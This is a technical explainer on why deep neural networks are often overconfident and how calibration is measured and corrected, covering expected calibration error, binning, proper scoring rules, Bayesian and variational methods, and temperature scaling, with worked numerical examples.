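# Why deep neural networks misjudge their own uncertainty, and whether probabilistic hybrids correct it

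## What a network's probabilities mean and how calibration is measured

A deep neural network is a function made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Training fits the many adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, to examples. Many networks output probabilities along with their answers. For example, an image classifier may give "dog" a probability of 0.8, and a weather model may forecast 14 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match observed frequencies. If a network is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right.

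Meteorologists were scoring probability forecasts of rain decades before anyone applied the idea to deep learning. Machine learning researchers began studying it seriously after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that trained networks are often overconfident. The match between confidence and accuracy matters whenever decisions depend on a network's confidence. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a diagnostic system should pass doubtful cases to a doctor.

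Hybrid models are one family of remedies. They keep the network as a backbone, the part that turns raw inputs into features or function values, and join it to an explicit probability distribution. Whether a hybrid's method is sound probability theory is a separate question from whether its stated uncertainty matches its errors, though the two are easily confused. Only measurement can answer the second question, and the measurements can also mislead.

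### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes outputs $K$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits, which can have any size and sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is the network's confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Tripling the logits to 6, 3 and 0 changes the probabilities to about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, which raises the confidence but leaves the prediction the same. The softmax guarantees only that the probabilities are positive and sum to one, so any match between them and real frequencies has to come from training.

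A regression network predicts a quantity instead of a class, and in its plainest form it outputs a single number with no uncertainty attached. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used the standard extension: the last layer has two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which together describe a normal distribution over the target $y$. A variance must be positive, so they passed the second output through the softplus function, $\log(1+e^a)$, and added a small floor such as $10^{-6}$. Training then minimises, for each example,

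$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}$$

The second term raises the loss when the variance is small and the error is large, while the first raises it whenever the variance grows. Suppose the prediction misses by 2. Leaving out the constant, the loss is 2.0 for a variance of 1 and 2.3 for a variance of 100. It reaches its minimum, 1.2, at a variance of 4, which is the squared error. Minimising the loss therefore moves the predicted variance towards the typical squared error on the *training* data, which is a problem for large networks. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a network fits every training target exactly, its errors there are near zero and its predicted variance shrinks with them.

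### Calibration and its standard measure

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration is the condition

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

No finite test set can check calibration directly, because confidence is continuous and few predictions share exactly the same value. The usual solution is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, the share of its predictions that are right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions fall in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

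Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of right predictions in the bin and conf is their average confidence. Take 100 predictions. On 60 of them the confidence is 0.95, and 48 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.15. On the other 40 the confidence is 0.65, and 26 are right, which is 0.65 exactly and leaves no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. On average, confidence is nine percentage points away from accuracy.

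This definition covers only the top class. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) explain in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* why that may not be enough. A diagnostic system might give a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The 10% matters greatly to the doctor, but top-label calibration does not constrain it. A stricter definition, class-wise calibration, requires the probabilities for each class to match that class's frequency. The strictest requires the whole vector of probabilities to match the class frequencies jointly. Most published ECE figures for classifiers use the top-label version.

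For regression the corresponding check is interval coverage. A model states an interval from $l_i$ to $u_i$ for each target $y_i$, and coverage is the share of targets that land inside:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,l_i \le y_i \le u_i\,]$$

If a network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian, its 90% interval is $\mu(x) \pm 1.645\,\sigma(x)$. If only 70% of the true values fall inside, the predicted variance is too small. To test all interval widths at once, one can compute the probability that each forecast gave to values at or below the observed one. These probabilities, called probability integral transform values, are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are calibrated.

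Coverage is an average over the test set, so it can hide poor coverage of hard cases. If a model covers 99% of easy cases and 54% of hard ones, and there are four easy cases for every hard one, its overall coverage is 90%. Conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to build prediction sets around any trained model, guarantees coverage on average if the held-out and test data are exchangeable (roughly, if their order carries no information). Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, notes that guaranteeing the same coverage for each individual input is generally impossible without assumptions about the data.

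### What calibration leaves out

Kumar and colleagues show that calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. In their example, a classifier outputs 0.5 for every photograph in a collection that is half dogs and half cats. Half of its predictions are right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it ignores the picture.

Forecasters have long known that good calibration does not make a forecast useful. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, observes that a meteorologist who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning will always be reliable, though few would find the forecast informative. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives an example with continuous outcomes. Its simulation first draws a number $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and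 variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. One forecaster sees $\mu$ and issues the correct distribution. Another does not see $\mu$ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the long-run distribution of outcomes. After 10,000 rounds, both passed the check for evenly spread transform values. Both forecasters' 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes, but the informed forecaster's interval is 3.3 units wide and the other's is 4.7.

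These two forecasters differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, whereas calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can narrow an interval by shrinking the variance, and a narrow interval that misses is worse than a wide one.

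Accuracy is also distinct from calibration. Tripling the logits in the example above changed the network's confidences but none of its predictions, so its accuracy stayed the same. A network can be badly calibrated even when it is right 95% of the time, and perfect calibration is possible at 50% accuracy.

Confidence can also be judged by how well it ranks right predictions above wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If a network puts 0.99 on all its right answers and 0.98 on all its wrong ones, its ranking is perfect but its calibration is terrible. The constant forecaster can be perfectly calibrated, but it scores only 0.5 on this measure because every comparison is a tie. A hospital needs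 good ranking to send the most doubtful tenth of its scans to a specialist, and good calibration to decide whether a 3% risk justifies a biopsy.

Ranking and calibration are related in one way. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) note in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* that the ROC curve is convex if and only if the calibration curve only rises, so that higher confidence always goes with higher accuracy. But a rising curve can still lie far from the diagonal.

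### Why the training loss is not a measure of calibration

Two older measures need no bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL), the usual training loss of a classifier, is the average penalty for the probability that the model gave to what happened. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcome, with $y_{ik}$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

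$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i) \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Some authors sum both scores over the data or leave out the factor $1/K$, so absolute values from different papers may not be comparable. Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities minimize the expected score. This makes them good training objectives but not measures of calibration, because a forecaster can lower either score by knowing more as well as by being better calibrated.

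The 100 predictions from the ECE example show this. We can treat each prediction as a forecast that the answer is right, which is a yes-or-no event, and compare three sets of confidences for the same answers. The network's original confidences are 0.95 and 0.65. The base-rate forecaster always uses 0.74, the overall accuracy. A recalibrated version replaces 0.95 with 0.80, the accuracy in that group.

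| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | NLL | Chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network: 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.2005 | 0.643 | 0.59 |
| Base rate: always 0.74 | 0 | 0.1924 | 0.573 | 0.50 |
| Recalibrated: 0.80 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.1870 | 0.559 | 0.59 |

Accuracy is 74% in every row. The network's confidences contain some information about which answers will be wrong, but they do worse on both scores than a constant confidence, which contains none. Recalibration keeps this information and removes the penalty for miscalibration.

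Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score splits in the same way:

$$\text{expected score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}$$

Uncertainty is the Brier score of a forecast that always gives the base rate, so it depends only on the data. Resolution measures how far the outcome frequencies behind different forecasts spread around the base rate. Reliability measures miscalibration, and zero is best. The Brier score is uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability, which for the network is 0.1924 − 0.0054 + 0.0135 = 0.2005. The base-rate forecast has zero resolution and zero reliability error, so its score equals the uncertainty. When forecasts are already calibrated, the reliability term is zero, and *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows that lowering the loss is then equivalent to increasing sharpness.

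A lower NLL need not mean better calibration. A network that is right on 95% of its cases and always outputs 0.99 has an ECE of 0.04 and an NLL of 0.240. The recalibrated row in the table has an ECE of zero but more than twice the NLL. Most users would want the more accurate network, and its lower NLL reflects that accuracy rather than better calibration. The log penalty also has no upper limit. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, warns that a single prediction can dominate the score, which is a particular worry when some of the test labels are wrong.

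The split suggests a way to measure calibration error with a proper score, by fitting the best possible correction to the network's outputs and seeing how much the loss falls. In the table, the Brier score falls from 0.2005 to 0.1870, and this drop of 0.0135 is exactly the reliability term. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) build an estimator on this idea and extend it to the absolute gaps that ECE uses. An imperfect correction recovers only part of the drop, so on held-out data their estimate is, in expectation, a lower bound on the true error.

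### Why ECE depends on the bins

Binning introduces two errors, and they push in opposite directions.

In wide bins, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel. If 32 of the 40 predictions at 0.65 in the example were right instead of 26, accuracy in both groups would be 0.80. The predictions at 0.65 would be underconfident by 0.15 and the others overconfident by 0.15, so the ECE with two bins would be 0.15. With all 100 predictions in one bin, average confidence would be 0.83 and accuracy 0.80, for an ECE of only 0.03. Kumar and colleagues proved that, leaving sampling noise aside, binning never overstates the calibration error. They also constructed cases in which the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect also occurs in real networks. For an image classifier on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, their root-mean-square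 version of the measure gave a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

Narrow bins have the opposite fault of overstating the error, because each holds few predictions. A bin with 13 predictions and a true accuracy of 0.7 will show a gap of about 0.1 on average by chance alone, and because ECE takes absolute values, gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences were distributed like those of a real image network. With 200 samples and 15 equal-width bins, the measured error was consistently large, though the true error was zero.

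The best number of bins therefore depends on the size of the test set. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) puts it in proportion to the cube root of the number of test examples, so a test set eight times as large justifies only twice as many bins. Most published work uses 15 bins whatever the size of the test set. The number of bins matters even more when confidences cluster at a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the confidence that GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, reported on a scale from 0 to 100 for its answers on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Most answers came with one of a few values, such as 90, 95 and 100, and going from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by about 13% of its value.

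A better estimator can remove the problem only by making an assumption about the calibration curve. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that assuming continuity is not enough, because for some continuous curves every estimator stays wrong by a constant, however much data it has. The paper obtains guaranteed upper bounds on calibration error by limiting how much the curve can go up and down in total, a condition that any steadily rising curve meets. That seems a mild assumption for a trained classifier.

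ECE can still reveal large differences in calibration. A drop from 0.15 to 0.02 on a test set of 10,000 is far too big for the bins to explain. Small differences are less reliable and can lead to wrong choices. Roelofs and colleagues compared three correction methods on each of ten trained image networks. Choosing the best method by standard ECE gave the same result as choosing by a careful curve-fitting estimate for only three networks. Their own variant of ECE, which puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin and uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises with confidence, gave the same result for seven.

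### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

A calibrated probability of 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. A fair coin lands heads half the time, for example, and no amount of study will improve on that forecast. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data should reduce it. A network trained without pictures of horses may give 0.5 to each of two labels when shown one, and training it on a few thousand such pictures would change those probabilities.

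Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a toy problem that contains both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The training set has 20 points from the curve $y = x^3$, each with random noise of standard deviation 3. Even someone who knew the curve exactly would miss the next observation by about 3, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. Many curves fit the 20 points equally well but diverge far to the right of the last one. The uncertainty about which curve is right is epistemic, and one new observation in that region would remove much of it.

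A network that outputs a mean and a variance has no separate output for epistemic uncertainty. As Jordahn and colleagues describe it, the variance absorbs all the remaining error as if it were all aleatoric. The training loss also constrains that variance only where there are training points. A single softmax vector has the same limitation. To represent ignorance explicitly, a model has to maintain several possible explanations of the data.

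### Prior, posterior and averaging

Bayesian inference does this with probability. Let $w$ stand for the unknown quantities, here the weights, and $D$ for the training data. The prior $p(w)$ is a distribution over weights before the data come in, often a normal distribution around zero. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the data under given weights. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution after taking the data into account:

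$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Predictions then average over the posterior instead of relying on one best setting:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Suppose a network's weights had only two possible settings, equally likely beforehand, and the data had probability 0.08 under the first and 0.02 under the second. The posterior probabilities of the settings would then be 0.8 and 0.2. If the first setting gives a new image a 0.9 chance of being a dog and the second gives it 0.4, the averaged prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Ordinary training would keep only the first setting, and the network would output 0.9.

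For regression the average separates the two kinds of uncertainty neatly. If each setting of the weights gives a mean $\mu_w(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2_w(x)$, the variance of the averaged prediction is

$$\underbrace{\text{average of } \sigma^2_w(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } \mu_w(x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Two equally probable settings that predict means of 2 and 4, each with variance 1, give an overall mean of 3 and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The second term is the variance between the predicted means, so it is zero when the settings predict the same mean. Both terms are model outputs, not observations, so the split is only as good as the model.

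### Variational inference

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a real network, because the denominator $p(D)$ requires an integral over every possible setting of millions of weights. Variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution $q(w)$ from a simpler family, most often an independent normal distribution for each weight with its own mean and variance. It adjusts the parameters of $q$ until $q$ is as close to the posterior as the family allows.

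"Near" here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w) - \log p(w)]$, which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The divergence from the posterior contains the posterior, which is the very thing no one can compute. But substituting Bayes' rule into it and rearranging gives an identity:

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}[\log p(D \mid w)] - \text{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)}_{\text{ELBO}} + \text{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\bigr)$$

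The last term is never negative, so the bracketed part is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The left side does not depend on $q$, so changing $q$ to raise the ELBO shrinks the last term by the same amount. Maximising the ELBO therefore finds the $q$ closest to the posterior without having to evaluate the posterior.

The ELBO's first term measures fit as the log-likelihood of the training data, averaged over weights drawn from $q$. Alone, it would concentrate $q$ on the best-fitting weights. The second term, the KL divergence, penalizes moving $q$ away from the prior. For one weight with a standard normal prior and $q$ normal with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \log s^2)$. With $m = 0$, the penalty is zero at $s = 1$, 1.8 at $s = 0.1$ and 4.1 at $s = 0.01$, so a weight ends up with a precise value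 only if the precision improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty. Training draws a random number $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, sets $w = m + s\varepsilon$, and follows the gradient with respect to $m$ and $s$. Huang writes the same objective with its sign reversed and a factor $\beta$ on the KL term; setting $\beta = 1$ recovers the negative ELBO.

This is all valid probability theory, but it doesn't guarantee calibration. Huang lists the ways it can fail: the prior or the likelihood may be wrong, or the family for $q$ may be too limited to resemble the posterior. Any of these can leave a Bayesian network no better calibrated than an ordinary one.

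### Three places to put the probability

Bayes' rule and the ELBO work the same way when the unknown quantity $w$ is something other than the weights. Hybrid models differ mainly in which unknown they give a distribution. They typically fit a single value for everything else, so they don't represent uncertainty about it.

A distribution over the weights describes uncertainty about which network is the right one, and predictions average over many networks. Variational dropout and Monte Carlo dropout, which both inject random noise into a network, are examples. This approach combines easily with a variance output. For instance, the network in *Sampling-free Variational Inference for Neural Networks with Multiplicative Activation Noise* (2021) predicts a mean and a log-variance for each target, and also computes the uncertainty in each of those two numbers that comes from the weights.

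In sequences such as sensor readings from a moving vehicle, the unknown is a hidden state $z_t$ that changes over time and that no instrument observes directly. One distribution, $p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})$, describes how the state changes, and another, $p(x_t \mid z_t)$, describes how it produces the reading $x_t$. In a deep Kalman filter, neural networks supply both distributions. The posterior represents uncertainty about where the vehicle is, but not about the learned laws of motion, because the networks' weights are single fitted values.

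A prior on the output function is a distribution over functions of the features $h(x)$ that the backbone computes from an input $x$. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, under which the function's values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. A kernel $k(h(x), h(x'))$ sets the covariance between the values at two inputs, and with common kernels this covariance shrinks as the features move apart. An input whose features lie far from all the training features therefore gets a wide distribution. Because distance is measured between features rather than raw inputs, the uncertainty at an unfamiliar input depends on where the backbone maps it.

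## How training makes networks overconfident

Most classifiers learn their probabilities by minimising negative log-likelihood (NLL). Only the true probabilities minimise expected NLL, yet this training produces overconfident networks. The usual explanation is that training minimises the average NLL over a finite set of examples instead of the expectation. A large network can lower that average by moving away from the true probabilities.

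### How a lower training loss can make probabilities worse

Suppose nine in ten patients with certain test results have a disease. If a training set contains ten such patients with identical records, nine ill and one healthy, a network has to give all ten the same probability, and NLL is lowest when that probability is 0.9. But if the records also contain an irrelevant detail, such as the time of the appointment, a large network can use it to single out the healthy patient. The network can then lower the NLL from 0.325 to almost zero by giving every training patient a probability close to 0 or 1, even though a new patient with the same test results still has a 0.9 chance of being ill.

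In a collection of photographs almost every input is unique, and modern networks are often large enough to classify all of them correctly. The loss can keep falling after that point. For two classes, let the margin $m$ be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. The loss on one example and its slope are

$$\ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

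A larger margin always means a lower loss. Once every training example is classified correctly, scaling up the weights of the last layer is enough to enlarge all the margins. This raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong, without changing any of the predicted classes.

Suppose a binary classifier is right on all of its training examples and on 90% of test examples, always with a gap of 2 between the two logits. Tripling the last layer's weights widens the gap to 6.

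| | Logit gap of 2 | Logit gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| Training NLL | 0.127 | 0.0025 |
| Training ECE | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Test accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Test NLL | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Test ECE | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Tripling the gap raises the loss on each wrong test prediction from 2.1 to 6.0, which outweighs the small reduction in loss on the 90% that are correct. Test NLL would be lowest at a gap of 2.2, where confidence matches the accuracy of 0.9. Training loss keeps falling as the gap grows past that point, because the network makes no errors on the training set.

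On the training data, tripling the weights improves calibration, since confidence and accuracy are now both close to 100%. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika et al., 2026) proves a general version of this. If a network with $K$ classes gets every training example right, its training ECE lies between $1/K$ times and $K-1$ times the average of $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is now the correct logit minus the largest other logit. As these margins grow, training ECE therefore approaches zero. The network still misclassifies some test examples, so the same growth can increase test ECE, which is why this kind of overconfidence is visible only on held-out data.

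### Long training runs

Gradient descent, the standard training method, takes repeated small steps down the slope of the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where those steps lead for a linear classifier whose training data a straight boundary can separate perfectly. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

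where $\hat{w}$ points towards the separating boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$. The length of the weights increases without limit while their direction settles down. Training loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. If the final boundary misclassifies even one example in a validation set, the validation loss eventually grows in proportion to $\log t$.

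The proof extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the rest stays fixed. But Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network, a standard type of image network. They trained it for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Epoch | 50 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
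| Length of last-layer weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% | 8.9% |

In the last 2,000 epochs, the weights grew, validation loss rose and the error stayed the same, much as in the two-class example. Earlier in the run, the error fell while the loss rose. Soudry and colleagues concluded that a rising validation loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and advised monitoring the error instead. That is good advice for someone who needs only the predicted class, but anyone who relies on the probabilities is worse off at epoch 4,000 than at epoch 50.

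Guo and colleagues had found the same split in a much deeper network, a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds a correction to its input. Late in training, after they cut the step size, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL got worse. They concluded that the network was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its choice of class.

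Stopping training early is an obvious remedy, but whether it reduces accuracy seems to depend on how noisy the labels are. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analysed linear classifiers with more parameters than examples and partly random labels. With a well-chosen stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as data accumulate. If training continues to convergence, the expected NLL is infinite and the calibration error persists. Fitting the noise also hurts accuracy. For a broad class of these problems, any classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to get close to the best possible error rate, whereas a polynomial number is enough with early stopping. In the CIFAR-10 run, by contrast, stopping at epoch 50, which had the lowest validation loss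 in the table, would have raised the error from 8.9% to 12.4%. Their proof also chooses the stopping time using the true weights, which are unknown in practice.

### Network size, normalisation and weight decay

Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, using 15 bins. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.9% on the same images. The ResNet was more accurate, so its higher ECE was not due to making more mistakes.

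"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" varied four features of image networks one at a time to find out why newer networks are worse calibrated than LeNet. Increasing the depth of a ResNet with 64 filters per layer, or the width of a 14-layer ResNet, substantially raised ECE, even where classification error fell. In a six-layer network, batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range during training, slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration, whatever the step size. The last feature was weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the training loss. In a 110-layer ResNet, stronger penalties kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best.

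The weight decay result follows from the argument about margins, because a penalty on size gives the loss a minimum at finite weights. In the two-class example, adding $0.025\,m^2$ to the training loss would stop the margin at 2.13, for a confidence of 0.89. A penalty one tenth as large would let it reach 3.9, for a confidence of 0.98. Neither setting uses test accuracy, so only held-out data can show that the first is about right. Early stopping has a related effect. Wu and colleagues compared the weights at each stopping time with those under a corresponding penalty, for a general class of convex problems that includes logistic regression. They showed that the two sets of weights differ in direction by at most 45 degrees, and that the early-stopped weights are between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long.

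Guo and colleagues said they could not pinpoint how batch normalisation affects the final predictions, and that they "cannot claim causality" for any of the four factors. Changing a network's depth also changes how fast it trains and how completely it fits the labels, and their experiments did not separate these effects. They found the link between size and overconfidence in the networks of 2017, and some later architectures do not show it.

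### Overconfidence without excess parameters

The argument so far applies only to networks that can fit every training label. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, found overconfidence without that condition. They studied logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through the function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, with many more examples than parameters. The labels came from a logistic model, so the classifier had the right form. Because the labels are noisy and the parameters few, no choice of weights gets every training example right. The training loss therefore has its minimum at finite weights, and scaling them up further raises it. The true probabilities minimise the expected NLL, so the only remaining source of error is estimating the weights from a finite sample.

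That turns out to be enough. With $n$ examples and $d$ inputs, both large and in a small fixed ratio, the gap between a stated probability $p$ above 0.5 and the true frequency is about $C_p\, d/n$, and $C_p$ is positive for every such $p$. For normally distributed inputs, Bai and colleagues give the true frequency exactly:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{f}=p) = \mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w_*\|}{\|\hat{w}\|}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w_*\|\sin\theta\; Z\right)\right]$$

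Here $w_*$ is the true weight vector, $\hat{w}$ the fitted one, $\theta$ the angle between them and $Z$ a standard normal variable. If the fit is perfect, the angle is zero, the lengths match and the right side is $p$. If the angle is not zero, the classifier's score misses part of the signal. The missing part acts like random noise, and the cosine shrinks what remains. For example, if both vectors have length 2 and the angle is 26 degrees, about 85% of the cases the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 are positive, even though the fitted weights have the right length.

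In simulations with 100 inputs, the classifier was overconfident at every ratio of inputs to examples from 0.01 to 0.25, and its overconfidence grew with the ratio. Bai and colleagues also fitted the multi-class version to 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes, with 3,072 pixel values per image. It was overconfident on the real labels and even more overconfident on artificial labels they generated from a logistic model, so a mismatch between model and data cannot be the whole cause.

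Overconfidence is not universal even in this setting. Bai and colleagues replaced the logistic function with a curve designed to produce underconfidence, and it did, though in simulation the effect appeared only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. Their analysis also concerns problems where the number of inputs grows with the data. Classical theory predicts that overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely when the number of inputs is fixed and the number of examples keeps growing.

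A model can therefore be overconfident without having excess parameters. But this kind of sampling error shrinks as $d/n$ falls, whereas a network that fits every noisy label can push its confidence towards 1 whatever the sample size. One wide ResNet that Guo and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 had an average confidence of 87% but an accuracy of 72%, and fitting every label probably contributed more to that gap than sampling error did.

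### Temperature scaling

If the logits have the right proportions and are merely too large, dividing them all by one number should repair the probabilities. Temperature scaling does this with a single parameter $T$, the temperature:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.87 at $T=1$ and 0.67 at $T=2$. As $T$ grows, all the probabilities approach $1/K$. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. To find $T$, one freezes the trained network and minimises NLL on a held-out validation set, which takes a fraction of a second. The network makes errors on this set that it doesn't make on the training set, so the loss is lowest at a sensible confidence. In the two-class example with a logit gap of 6, a temperature of about 2.7 is best, and it brings the gap back to 2.2 and the confidence to 0.9.

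Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3% for the 110-layer ResNet and from 4.9% to 2.0% for LeNet. It made little difference to a network that was already well calibrated, whose ECE on a set of Reuters news articles rose from 0.85% to 0.91%.

More flexible corrections did no better. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset, reached an ECE of 1.3% on the same ResNet, and its multipliers came out almost equal. Matrix scaling lets every corrected logit depend on all the original ones. For 100 classes that takes 10,100 parameters, which Guo and colleagues fitted to 5,000 validation images. The correction overfitted so badly that ECE was higher than with no correction, at 25.5%.

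*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes a theoretical case in which adjusting the temperature alone can eliminate calibration error. The case is a linear classifier for two equally common classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with different means and the same covariance. How well the classifier separates the classes depends only on the direction of its weights, but its confidence also depends on their length. For any direction, some rescaling of the weights brings the calibration error to zero, and rescaling the weights is equivalent to changing the temperature. If one class is more common than the other, the correction also needs an offset, and with more than two classes it generally needs a full matrix.

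### What one temperature cannot repair

A single temperature cannot correct two groups of predictions that are miscalibrated by different amounts. In the earlier ECE example, 60 of the 100 predictions had a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the other 40 had 0.65 for both. If these predictions came from a two-class network, the temperature that minimises NLL would be about 2.03, which changes the confidences to 0.81 and 0.58. ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.036, but the second group, which was perfectly calibrated, is now underconfident by seven percentage points.

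With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of predictions by confidence, so it cannot help a hospital decide which scans to check first. It uses the same temperature for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, fitted to validation data that may not resemble the data in use.

More parameters can help if something prevents overfitting. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a trained model with a dataset. It ranked the corrections by how much they lowered the Brier score. A correction uses only the network's outputs and cannot add information about the answer, so any improvement must come from better calibration.

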